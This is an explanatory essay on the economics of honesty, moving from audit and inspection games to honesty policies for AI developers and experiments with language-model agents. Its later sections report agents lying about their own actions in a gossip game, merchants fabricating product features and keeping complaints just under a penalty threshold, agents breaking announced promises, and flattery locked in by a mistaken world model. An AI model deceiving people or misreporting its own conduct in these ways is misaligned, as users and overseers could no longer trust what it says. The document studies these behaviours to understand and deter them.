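The client's own incentives affect how often he audits. Suppose a lie gains the contractor 2 if he doesn't audit and costs her 8 if he does. An unaudited lie costs him 5. An audit costs him 1 and recovers the 5 if she lied. Game theorists call this an inspection game. The contractor's payoff is listed first.

| | Client audits | Client doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
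| **Contractor tells the truth** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Contractor lies** | −8, −1 | 2, −5 |

Neither player can settle on one action. If the client always audited, the contractor would always tell the truth. He would then stop auditing, and she would start to lie. In equilibrium, each must therefore leave the other indifferent. If he audits with probability *a*, lying brings her

2(1 − *a*) − 8*a* = 2 − 10*a*,

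which is zero when *a* is 20%. If she lies with probability *b*, an audit recovers 5*b* on average, which covers its cost of 1 when *b* is also 20%. The client's expected loss is 1 per report whether he audits or not.

A heavier penalty doesn't reduce lying in this equilibrium. If she lost 18 whenever he audited a lie, he would need to audit only 10% of reports to keep her indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and she would still lie 20% of the time. She lies less only if audits become cheaper or recover more.

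The client does much better if he can commit to auditing 21% of reports. Lying then brings her 0.79 × 2 − 0.21 × 8 = −0.1, so she tells the truth, and he spends 0.21 per report on audits instead of losing 1. But once she is honest, audits waste his money and he would rather skip them. If she expects him to, she goes back to lying. He could make the commitment believable by paying an inspector in advance and letting a public lottery choose which jobs to audit.

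In the evidence games of Hart and colleagues, the client didn't need to commit to a policy in advance. Looking at the evidence was free, so he had no reason to stop looking once contractors were honest.

### Which reports to check

A client who can commit can also check some reports more often than others. Economists call such audits costly state verification, and *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) traces their study to a 1979 paper by Townsend.

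Suppose, for example, that a lender advances the contractor 0.28 for a project whose profit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only she sees the profit, but the lender can verify it for 0.1. She agrees to repay 0.4. If she says she can't, the lender checks her accounts and takes all the profit. She therefore gains nothing by understating it. If the profit is above 0.4, claiming that she can't repay leads to a check, and she loses all of it instead of 0.4. If it is lower, the lender takes all of it anyway.

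The lender receives 0.4 in 60% of cases and an average of 0.2 in the rest, for an expected total of 0.32. Audits cost 0.04 on average, which leaves the 0.28 he lent. Checking every report would cost him 0.1. He still has to commit to the audits in advance, because contractors who report a low profit are telling the truth, so he would rather save the cost of checking them.

A contractor who reports the score of her last job wants to exaggerate, so the client should check high claims most often. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) work out how often the client must check each claim. They require truth-telling to be weakly dominant, meaning that lying never pays more than telling the truth, whatever other agents do. They also require that an honest agent never gets less than her true score, and that no penalty takes an agent's payment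 below −ξ.

In their scheme, the client pays a fixed amount γ to anyone who claims γ or less, without checking. He pays a higher claim *x* in full unless he audits it and finds it false, in which case the contractor has to pay him ξ. He chooses the audit probability *a* so that every such lie is worth exactly γ on average:

(1 − *a*)*x* − *a*ξ = γ,

which gives

*a* = (*x* − γ)/(*x* + ξ).

The truth always gets her at least γ, so she can't gain by lying.

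Suppose scores are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.2. If the client can only withhold payment (ξ = 0), he audits a claim of 0.8 with probability 75% and audits 48% of all claims. He overpays by 0.02 on average, because contractors who scored below 0.2 still get 0.2. If he can also impose a penalty of 1, he needs to audit only 19% of claims. Meir and colleagues prove that for any scheme meeting their requirements, some scheme of this form needs no more audits and overpays by no more. A client who can only withhold payment and refuses to overpay anyone has to audit everybody if he might meet a contractor who scored 0.

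This scheme needs perfect audits. An inspector who measured 0.79 would make an honest claim of 0.8 look like a lie. For noisy audits, Meir and colleagues stop penalising mismatches. In their simplest version, the client audits a claim of *x* with probability *x*. He pays *x* + ¼ if he doesn't audit, and 2*s* − ¾ if he does, where *s* is the measured score. If a contractor's true score is *t* and measurements are right on average, she expects

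*x*(2*t* − ¾) + (1 − *x*)(*x* + ¼) = ¼ + 2*tx* − *x*²,

which is highest when *x* = *t*. With a true score of 0.6, she expects 0.61 from the truth and 0.52 from claiming 0.9.

Honest contractors still gain or lose from the inspector's errors on a particular job, but the gains and losses cancel out on average. The payment after an audit depends only on the measured score, so the client never has to decide whether the contractor lied. With the same spread of scores as before, the client audits half of all claims and overpays by 1/12 on average. A contractor may have to pay the client as much as ¾ after a bad measurement.

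### Truth without any audits

Suppose the client knows exactly how many contractors have each score but not which contractors they are. Meir and colleagues describe a scheme for this case:

1. Every contractor claims a score, and the client counts the claims.
2. He looks for the highest score that more contractors have claimed than actually have it.
3. If he finds one, he audits everyone who claimed it. He pays them almost exactly what he measures, with a small deduction for a false claim.
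4. He pays everyone else what they claimed. Everybody also gets a tiny bonus.

For example, three contractors might have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the one with 0.2 claims 0.8, two contractors have claimed a score that only one has, so the client audits both. The liar gets about 0.2 and the honest one about 0.8. When contractors exaggerate, at least one of those the client audits must be lying, and that contractor would have done better to tell the truth.

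Meir and colleagues prove that the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to tell the truth. The counts then match, so the client audits nobody. The client's knowledge of the true counts also rules out coordinated lies, which were still possible under the website's simplest payments to plumbers' clients.

Meir and colleagues call this a toy mechanism and think a client is unlikely to have such exact information. If the client's figures wrongly showed two contractors with a score of 0.8, a second contractor could claim that score without being audited.

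### When exclusion is the only penalty

Dai and colleagues consider a planner who can't charge or pay anyone. Suppose five contractors share a crane. Every morning, each learns how much the crane would be worth to her that day, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a value to the planner. He lends it to whoever claims the highest value. He can audit her afterwards and learn its true value to her, but by then she has used the crane, so all he can do is exclude her from using it again.

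Suppose first that the planner audits each day with a fixed probability *p*. A lie gains a contractor at most 1 today, and with probability *p* she loses all her future use of the crane. She tells the truth as long as that future use is worth more than 1/*p*. If *p* is 0.1, the total loss from lending the crane to the wrong person is at most 5 × 4/0.1 = 200 by Dai and colleagues' formula, however long the scheme lasts, but the planner has to audit one day in ten on average.

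Their improved mechanism, AdaAudit, adjusts the audits to what each contractor stands to lose. The idea is easiest to see if the planner knows what her future use is worth:

1. **He audits with a probability of one divided by the value of her future use.** If she can expect to gain 0.2 a day and 500 days remain, her future use is worth 100, so he audits her wins 1% of the time. With 50 days left, he audits 10% of them, and in the last five days he audits them all.
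2. **He excludes anyone he catches exaggerating.** Near the end, a contractor whose future use is worth less than 1 may lie even though she is sure to lose it. She can do this only once, so the total damage is small.

Lies on the last few days don't lead to lying from the start, because earlier on a contractor still has many useful days to lose. In the kitchen trade, by contrast, cooperation broke down all the way back to the first day.

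In practice, the planner doesn't know what the crane will be worth to each contractor, so he has to estimate it from how often she has won. She might try to distort this estimate. AdaAudit therefore adds two more steps:

3. **He announces each estimate and lets everyone object.** If it is too high, he will audit that contractor too rarely, and her rivals have a reason to complain. If it is too low, he will audit her too often, and she has a reason to complain herself.
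4. **He starts an estimate again if anyone objects.**

Dai and colleagues prove that AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which the total loss is at most the square of the number of contractors, here 25, however long the scheme lasts. The expected number of audits grows only with the logarithm of the scheme's length. They assume that the planner commits to the rules, that the contractors know how valuable the crane tends to be to one another, and that at least one of them always values it at or above some minimum *c*. This result shows only that such an equilibrium exists, whereas the limit for fixed-rate audits applies to every equilibrium.

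The rule also needs a large safety margin. The planner sets the audit probability at

4(1 + *K*²) / (days left × estimated share of wins × *c*),

or at 1 if this is higher, where *K* is the number of contractors. If each of the five wins a fifth of the time and *c* is 0.5, he audits every win for the last 1,040 days. Over 100,000 days, he would make about 5,800 audits once the estimates had settled. A fixed rate with the same number of audits would only limit the loss to about 345, so AdaAudit is a great improvement for very long schemes. In a scheme of 1,000 days, it would audit every win.

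### Costs inside the liar

A contractor may also have reasons not to lie even if nobody would punish her. Faking invoices may take time, or she may dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that such deterrents usually lead to moderate exaggeration rather than honesty. A fixed chance of an audit has the same effect if penalties rise faster than the size of the lie.

Suppose, in this model, that a client pays a contractor his estimate of her score. Scores are again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a false claim costs her *k* times the square of the exaggeration, with *k* = 5. In the equilibrium that Kartik, the paper's author, studies, a contractor who scored 0.5 claims about 0.6. The client expects this and pays her 0.5. The exaggeration costs her 0.05 and deceives nobody, but she can't gain by stopping, because he would take a claim of 0.5 to mean 0.4.

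The best contractors have little room to exaggerate, because nobody can claim more than 1. Everyone who scored above about 0.84 claims a perfect job, and the client pays them all 0.92. Kartik proves that when telling the truth costs less than any lie, complete separation, in which each score leads to a different claim, is impossible however high the cost of lying. But higher costs reduce both the exaggeration and the number of contractors who make the same claim. At *k* = 50, contractors exaggerate by about 0.01 at most scores, and only those who scored above 0.98 claim a perfect job. If *k* is 0.5 or less, there is an equilibrium in which everybody claims a perfect job and the client learns nothing.

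A very small dislike of lying can be enough to sustain honesty if somebody else knows the truth. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013) give a two-player example in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*. Suppose Ann and Bob both know whether Ann's job for a client went well. The client pays Ann 3 if she says it did and 1 if she says it didn't, but fines her 3 if Bob's report differs from hers. Bob's pay is the same whatever he reports, so even a slight dislike of lying leads him to tell the truth, and Ann then earns more by telling the truth too.

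Bob's report doesn't affect his own payoff, so if he prefers honesty even slightly, telling the truth is his dominant strategy. After a bad job, Ann then expects 3 − 3 = 0 from lying and 1 from telling the truth, so she tells the truth too. A slight preference for honesty would also give Carol a reason to tell the truth, since she is indifferent between truth and lies in the three-player folk theorems.

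Ann and Bob can't sustain an agreed lie under this scheme, because Bob prefers to tell the truth whatever Ann says. But that preference has to outweigh every other influence on him. If Ann can secretly offer him two pence to support her story, a preference worth a penny won't keep him honest. The scheme also depends on Bob knowing what happened.

Experiments suggest that many people dislike lying. Kartik cites laboratory studies in which senders reveal more than they would if they cared only about money. A meta-study by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) likewise found that people lie much less than would maximise their earnings. A client can't tell from these averages which contractors share this dislike, or whether it would survive a much larger temptation.

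### Logs that reveal later changes

A contractor who reports honestly may later want to change the record. A tamper-evident log reveals such changes. Each entry carries a short code, called a hash, which a computer calculates from the entry's text and the previous entry's code. If the contractor changes one word in entry 12, the codes of that entry and all later entries change. A client who saved the code of entry 30 before the change can recalculate the codes and discover that somebody has altered the log.

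This works only if someone else has kept a code. Otherwise, the contractor can rewrite entry 12 and recalculate everything after it. She could also drop the latest entries, or keep two logs and show each client the one he would prefer. Regularly publishing the newest code where all clients look prevents all of this.

In Pei's models, the power to edit records freely destroyed cooperation. A log of this kind removes that power, but it can't make the entries true. If the contractor writes "no leaks" on the day the roof leaks, the log will preserve the lie. It would also have preserved all the unsupported memories that Liu and Zhao found. And if the contractor never enters a job, the chain of codes will have no gap to reveal the omission.

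An agent can help clients notice missing results by entering each job when it starts, before she knows how it will go, and having the client sign the entry. If the result never appears, later clients can treat its absence like a missing certificate. Clients can encourage these early entries by ignoring any success that lacks one. Publishing the dates of jobs helped in Ali and Miller's model because it also made missing results noticeable.

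### Proving that one has forgotten

The remedies so far preserve information, but agents sometimes do better if they can prove they have destroyed it. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine a pill that a player takes in front of the others to forget chosen facts. People have no such pill, and someone who promises to forget may be pretending. Schlegel and Sun argue that software agents could come close by running in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner. Outsiders can verify which program is running there, so an agent can prove that its program deletes what it has learned. However, researchers have extracted secrets from these environments by observing side effects such as the timing of memory access.

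Provable forgetting can help someone sell information honestly. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but once he has seen it, he no longer needs to buy it. The seller may therefore refuse to show it, so the buyer has to rely on her description of it. In Schlegel and Sun's solution, the buyer pays an intermediary before inspecting the information. If he doesn't want it, he provably forgets it and gets his money back. The seller can therefore let him check her claims without giving the information away.

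The contractor could use the same method to let a client's software read her private job diary, confirm that she has handled similar roofs, and delete everything else it read. She would lose one excuse for refusing to share the diary. The client would still have to trust that the diary was accurate.

Forgetting can also remove a reason to hide the truth. Schlegel and Sun describe a shopkeeper who serves the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, he charges 0.3 that day and doubles the price on the second day if the customer bought on the first. Customers who value the product at between 0.3 and 0.6 therefore refuse a first-day price they would otherwise accept, to avoid revealing that they would pay more. The shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average.

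If the seller provably forgets the customer overnight, he charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average. The customer has no reason to hide anything and buys whenever the product is worth more to her than its price. A believable promise to keep the price at 0.5 would have the same effect.

The contractor can't easily hide a bad job through provable forgetting. If clients can see that she has used it, they can treat it like a withheld certificate, unless they think she might have had an innocent reason.

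### Promises to someone whose memory one controls

In all these cases, the agent chooses what to forget, but an AI developer can make that choice for its systems. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden considers how a developer could make believable promises to an AI whose goals differ from the developer's. For example, the developer might offer to reward the AI for evidence that it is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers didn't intend. But developers control much of what AIs remember and perceive, and they regularly test AIs in invented situations, so an AI that receives such an offer could reasonably suspect another test.

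Suppose giving up the evidence lowers the AI's payoff by 1 and the promised reward raises it by 3. The AI should accept only if at least a third of such offers are genuine. If the developer makes nine fake offers for every real one, the AI should refuse them all. The developer also can't earn the AI's trust through repeated dealings if it erases the AI's memory of every broken promise. *q* is then zero for the AI's own reaction, so that reaction gives even a very patient developer no reason to keep its word.

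Finnveden makes three proposals, which a developer could combine:

- **Never fake a deal.** Developers would go on using invented situations in other tests, but not ones that resemble offers they may later want an AI to believe.
- **Use an honesty string.** The developer would choose a particular piece of text and never lie to an AI when that text is present. It would filter the text out of messages from users, so that they couldn't misuse it.
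- **Compensate AIs for harm.** If an AI helped the developer at its own expense because of a false offer, the developer would try to make up for it later. An AI that believed this could act on the offer even if it might be fake.

The compensation proposal requires the developer to keep the AI's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and, ideally, the messages it saw. Finnveden hopes future investigators could use them to work out what the AI had lost.

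Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into sample rules for a company. Only designated administrators could use the honesty string, which in this draft is a pair of tags around a statement. The company would train its AIs to tell the real tags from similar text and would log every known use. A compliance officer would review the log and publish a report every quarter. The company would keep the weights of every system it released and promise not to remove evidence of its own violations from new systems' training data.

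The draft allows two exceptions. False statements may appear between the tags in the text an AI first learns language from, since that text may include discussions of the policy. The company may also test some AIs with false statements between the tags if it has trained those AIs not to trust the tags. Forethought presents the draft as a rough research note. It doesn't explain how the company could change the policy, and it states only a broad intention to offer compensation.

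The main difficulty is that an AI learns about the policy from material the company has selected. A deceptive company could invent the policy, the log and the quarterly reports. Forethought thinks advanced AIs may recognise genuine public discussion, or may judge that a company is unlikely to fake it. Finnveden also considers using a cryptographic key to prove who is speaking, but he knows of no method that a language model could check without outside tools, which the company might also control.

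The rules on public reports and whistleblowers may therefore matter more than the tags. An AI may never find out that the company broke a promise, but employees and outsiders can, and the company can't edit their memories. The company's incentive to be honest depends on how likely these people are to notice a breach and how severely they can penalize it.

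## Whether self-interested learners reach honesty and stay there

The arguments so far assume that agents know the game and can work out their best responses. Many agents instead learn by trial and error. A self-interested learner shifts towards behaviour that has raised its own payoff. It may never find an honest equilibrium even when one exists, and it may drift away from one it has found.

### Learning to defect

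Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, illustrate the problem with the Traveler's Dilemma. Two agents provide a service together, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent earns the lower of the two qualities, plus 4 if its own part was worse or plus 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and so on down. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0 and get 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld say typical learning methods that consider only the learner's own payoff would end up there.

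The prisoner's dilemma played once has the same problem. Suppose the contractor and the client each cooperate 90% of the time, which gives each of them 2.89 on average. If the contractor tries cooperating 80% of the time, she gets 3.08, so she learns to cooperate less, and so does the client. Once both cooperate 80% of the time, each gets only 2.76, but either could still gain by defecting more. They continue until both always defect and get 1 each.

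Repeating the game helps only if the learners can remember earlier rounds, because otherwise they can't respond to what their partner did. With memory, they could learn grim trigger, which is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5. But Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning methods still led to mutual defection in repeated games. One likely reason is that early in training the partner behaves almost at random, so cooperating brings no reward. Each learner discovers that defecting brings more reward before the other has learned to retaliate, and once both defect, neither gains by changing alone.

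### How many cooperators it takes

Whether cooperation spreads can therefore depend on how many agents already cooperate. Suppose a large population consists of constant defectors and conditional cooperators, who cooperate until the record shows a breach and then defect forever. Agents meet in random pairs and play the repeated game with δ = 0.9 and the usual payoffs. From time to time they compare earnings, and some switch to whichever rule earns more.

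With a true record, the averages are the same as for the landlord and the contractor: 3 each for two cooperators, 1 each for two defectors, and 0.9 for a cooperator who meets a defector, who gets 1.4. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, cooperators do better when

3*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*) > 1.4*x* + (1 − *x*),

which means *x* must be above 0.1/1.7, or about 6%. At 5%, cooperators average 1.005 and defectors 1.02, so cooperation dies out. At 10%, they average 1.11 and 1.04, so it spreads.

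Now suppose the record shows each breach only with probability *q*, and cooperators react only to the record. Until a breach appears on it, the defector gets 5 every period and the cooperator gets 0. The defector's average payoff *D* against a cooperator then satisfies

*D* = 0.1 × 5 + 0.9[*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*)*D*],

so *D* = (0.5 + 0.9*q*)/(0.1 + 0.9*q*). The cooperator's average against a defector is 0.9*q*/(0.1 + 0.9*q*).

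| Chance that the record shows a breach | Cooperator's payoff against a defector | Defector's payoff against a cooperator | Share of cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 2.23 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.11 | No share is enough |

At *q* = 0.25, cooperators average more than defectors when their share *x* satisfies 3*x* + 0.69(1 − *x*) > 2.23*x* + (1 − *x*), which requires *x* to be above about 29%. At *q* = 0.1, a defector surrounded by cooperators averages 3.11, more than the 3 that cooperators get from one another, so even a population of only conditional cooperators would lose members to defection. The dividing line is *q* = 1/9, the same detection rate that the landlord needed.

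Cooperators can start from a smaller share if they tend to deal with one another. When cooperators are so rare that defectors hardly ever meet them, defectors earn about 1 on average. Cooperators earn more than that once about 5% of their partners are also cooperators if the record is accurate, or 13% if it shows only one in four breaches.

### What keeps cooperation stable

Patience can make up for an incomplete record. At δ = 0.99, cooperators can spread once they make up about 5% of the population, even if only one breach in ten is recorded. Agents also need a lasting identity, because a defector that can take a new name after each breach always has a clean record.

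Small changes in these conditions can have large effects. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a 2015 study by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network hear from one another about defections. As the conditions gradually changed, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly dropped from all the players to none.

Retaliation also has to allow for mistakes. As with the landlord's inspector, a 5% chance of a false breach in each period cuts two cooperators' average payoff to 2.38 if they then defect forever. They could instead defect for a fixed time and then cooperate again. When the record is accurate, two periods of defection are enough to deter an occasional cheat, who gains 2 by cheating and then loses 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42. But a constant defector can cheat a forgiving partner again each time the punishment ends, so forgiving cooperators need greater initial numbers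 than unforgiving ones to become established.

| Length of punishment | Share of cooperators needed if the record is accurate | Average payoff of two cooperators with false breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Two periods | 41% | 2.84 |
| Five periods | 16% | 2.69 |
| Forever | 6% | 2.38 |

A population would therefore do best to punish harshly while defectors are common and become more forgiving later, but the learning process does not guarantee that it will do so.

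Cooperation can also decay after it has spread. When everybody cooperates, agents that ignore the record earn as much as agents that check it, so learners have no reason to keep checking. If more than 44% of the population stop checking a true record, a defector averages over 3, and defecting again earns more than cooperating. With a record that shows only one breach in four, 28% is enough. A few remaining defectors can help prevent this, because they exploit agents that ignore the record more than those that check it.

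### Learners that take account of learning

An ordinary learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed and adjusts its own to raise its payoff. In opponent shaping, a learner also considers how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes one such method, LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. Independently trained agents kept defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but LOLA agents, which had an explicit model of their opponent, learned to play tit-for-tat. They cooperated first and defected only after the other had defected. M-FOS, a successor from 2022, shaped opponents without such a model.

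Shaping a partner doesn't have to be fair. In an extortion strategy, which Press and Dyson described in 2012, a player rewards the partner just enough to make cooperation worthwhile and keeps most of the gains. With the payoffs used here, the contractor could follow this rule after each round:

- If both cooperated, she cooperates with probability 11/13.
- If only she cooperated, she cooperates with probability ½.
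- If only the client cooperated, she cooperates with probability 7/26.
- If both defected, she defects.

If the client always defects, both soon get 1 every period. If he always cooperates, he averages 1.91 and she 3.73, ignoring discounting. A client who learns only from his own payoff will therefore learn to cooperate, although her gain above 1 is three times his. But if both learn this way, they end up defecting forever, and each would then do better by cooperating more.

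Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) find in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that mutual pressure of this kind can lead to cooperation. They trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple opponents that reacted to the previous round with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities. Nobody told the agents which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to work it out from how the opponent played.

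Agents trained this way learned to cooperate under both learning methods the researchers tried. Agents ended up defecting when the researchers identified the opponents in advance or trained the learners only against one another.

To explain the difference, Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages. Agents trained against the simple opponents learned to adapt within a single game to whomever they met. They then froze one of these adaptable agents and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two extortionate agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both gradually became cooperative.

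The researchers supplied the varied opponents, which played the same role in this experiment as the starting share did in the population example. The agents also saw each other's actions without error, so the result concerns cooperative behaviour and doesn't show that learners would report their past truthfully.

Researchers have also tried shaping with language models. In one experiment in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a shaper and an ordinary learner played a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper's payoffs had been changed to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. The learner still had a reason to defect, yet the two reached mutual cooperation in every run, with average payoffs per step of 5.88 for the shaper and 2.86 for the learner. This shows that an agent that does best under mutual cooperation can teach another to cooperate, but not that two agents with the usual payoffs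 would learn to do so.

### Gossip among language models

In most experiments on lying by language-model agents, the lies are about goods or intentions. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the contractor's problem, because its agents can misreport what they and others did.

The ALIGN system uses a donation game. In each round, a donor can pay 1 to give a recipient 5. The two never meet again, and each switches roles for the next round, so the donor will then depend on a different player's generosity. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, but the recipient then sends everyone a message about it, in a tone that ranges from praise to criticism. If the others refuse to help anyone with a bad reputation, a donor who gives loses 1 now but preserves a gift worth 5δ next round. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.2. Universal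 defection is also an equilibrium, with or without gossip.

The researchers told the agents to maximise their own long-run payoffs, with δ = 0.99 in the main tests. They also ran a version in which donors could describe their own actions, truthfully or not, alongside the recipient's message. The first three columns of figures show how often the agents cooperated, and the last shows how often donors described their actions truthfully.

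| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip and self-reports | Truthful self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% | 15% |
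| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Gossip raised cooperation for all eight models. But when donors could also speak for themselves, cooperation collapsed for three of them, even though recipients could still report what had happened. In one example, a Qwen donor refused to give but claimed it had. It reasoned that the recipient would contradict it, but that later agents might not know whom to believe. Zhu and colleagues call this short-sighted, because these agents ended up with low payoffs. But refusing is a best response once everyone else refuses, so the low payoffs don't show that each refusal was a mistake.

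Some of the cooperation wasn't self-interested either. At δ = 0.1, a self-interested agent no longer gains by giving. DeepSeek Reasoner never gave and o4-mini gave only 1% of the time, but GPT-4o Mini gave every time. At δ = 0.5, where cooperation can again be an equilibrium, DeepSeek Reasoner gave 80% of the time and o4-mini 97%. These two models are therefore better evidence about self-interested agents than GPT-4o Mini.

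Gossip also depends on a shared language. When recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, o4-mini's cooperation was 99% if the agents knew that 1 meant approval, but fell to 20% if nobody had told them what the numbers meant.

To test whether agents exclude defectors, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never gossiped. In the donation game, the others cooperated with it between 0% and 31% of the time, much less than with one another. In a second game, three chat models cooperated with the defector more often than with the other agents. DeepSeek Chat cooperated with the defector every time and with the others 68% of the time. For some models, these results contradict the researchers' conclusion that their agents reliably identify and exclude defectors.

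The design also makes truthful gossip easy, because a recipient has nothing obvious to gain from a false report. In Ali and Miller's model, by contrast, a victim could benefit by hiding a breach from the next partner. The experiment doesn't test whether witnesses stay honest when they have such an incentive to lie.

### Sellers that lie about their goods

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied language models that write product listings for competing merchants. The models could claim features that a product didn't have, such as "fully waterproof". Even when the models were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

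The platform in this simulation can't check the products. It sees only complaints, and satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake. The researchers therefore lower a merchant's reputation in each round by

*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

where *r* is its current reputation between 0 and 1, *D* is its complaint rate, and *c* sets the overall severity. The platform ignores complaints up to the level τ, which protects honest sellers. The factor (1 + λ*r*) makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because the researchers assume that buyers check them less carefully. With λ at about 3.6, a fully trusted seller loses 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with no reputation. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty.

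The penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. The researchers then added a short note to a merchant's instructions after any round in which its score had fallen, suggesting that it reconsider whatever might have hurt its reputation and sales. The note didn't mention honesty, but fabrication fell sharply. A general note of the same length, added at the same moments, had almost no effect. The merchants seem to have needed help connecting the lost sales with their false claims.

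Without memory, merchants became more honest while their scores were falling, then began lying again once their reputations recovered. When the note stayed in place for the rest of the run, fabrication settled at 0.20 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.16 for Gemma-3-27B, the two models that had fabricated most. Compared with merchants that faced no penalty, fabrication was lower by about 0.6 for these two models, and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the other two.

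Yang and colleagues describe this as self-interested honesty, because merchants lied freely when they faced no penalty for it. But complete honesty isn't a best response to their rule, because a merchant that understood the rule perfectly could fabricate just enough to keep complaints at τ and avoid any penalty. The researchers put the resulting harm to buyers at 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, rising to 0.125 if false complaints became four times as common. When they told language models to exploit this allowance, the models lied too much and lost their reputations.

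### Announcements about what comes next

A third kind of lie concerns intentions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five language-model agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do. Announcements were free and not binding. After seeing the results, the agents rated one another's trustworthiness and carried those ratings into the next round.

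How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. When all five agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 62% of its announcements, GPT-5.2 between 15% and 97%, and Llama 4 Maverick between 10% and 99%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agent's private plan already described the lie over 90% of the time. The models also generate these plans as text, so the plans may not show what produced the choice.

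Some agents became more honest with experience, and others became less honest. In one game, each diner orders a cheap or an expensive meal and the group splits the bill. Ordering the expensive meal is a dominant strategy, but everyone gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. Claude agents broke all their announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT agents in the same game broke at least 90% throughout. In another game, about who will give up some payoff for the group, GPT agents broke 10% of their announcements at first and over 30% later.

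Honest announcements didn't necessarily bring cooperation. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents in the restaurant game, nearly all of them first promised to order cheaply and then ordered the expensive meal. By the fourth round, all of them announced the expensive meal and ordered it. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, while their payoffs stayed at 2. They had learned to be honest about not cooperating, as in the single-round game, where lying gains nothing.

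Llama agents did the opposite when they played among themselves. They announced the expensive meal but almost always ordered the cheap one, so they broke 98% of their promises and still averaged 2.99. A high rate of broken promises therefore doesn't show that agents are exploiting one another.

Agents that believed announcements did badly in mixed groups. A single Llama agent tended to order cheaply when the others said they would. Among four GPT agents it averaged 0.82 while they averaged 2.37, and among four Claude agents it averaged 0.02 while they averaged 2.62. It did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else's promises. These gaps lasted for all ten rounds, although the Llama agent saw what the others had done after every round.

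### Learning the wrong lesson

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that an agent with a wrong model of the world can also misread its own experience and settle permanently on deception, even when honesty would earn a higher reward.

In one of their examples, a system can flatter a user or tell the truth, and either answer may earn a reward. The system wrongly assumes that the two chances of a reward always add up to 100%. Suppose the truth would earn a reward 80% of the time and flattery 60%. A system that starts by flattering earns a reward 60% of the time, infers that the truth would earn one only 40% of the time, and keeps flattering. A system that starts by telling the truth stays truthful. If the truth earned a reward 40% of the time and flattery 30%, whichever answer the system tried would look worse than the other, so it would keep switching. The system reliably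 settles on the truth only if the truth earns a reward more than half the time and flattery less than half.

Their model of deliberate deception concerns the risk of getting caught. Suppose honesty pays 10, successful deception pays 100, and getting caught costs 100. Deception is worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is below

(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 45%.

Suppose the real risk is 80%, so deception loses 60 on average. An agent that could learn this would stop. But if the agent can't believe in any risk above 10%, repeated failures can only raise its estimate to 10%, and it will still expect deception to gain 80 on average. No amount of evidence will change that expectation, and neither will raising the real risk.

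A contractor in the population example could fall into the same trap. If the record shows one breach in four and all her partners are conditional cooperators, she averages 3 by cooperating and 2.23 by always defecting. But if she can't believe that the record shows more than one breach in ten, she expects 3.11 from defecting and keeps defecting.

An agent that can imagine both low and high risks won't settle on deception while the real risk is above 45%, because trying deception reveals the danger. But it learns nothing about the risk while it stays honest, so it could come to underestimate the risk and try deception again. Only an agent that can't believe the risk is below 45% always stays honest, and it would do so even if the real risk were zero.

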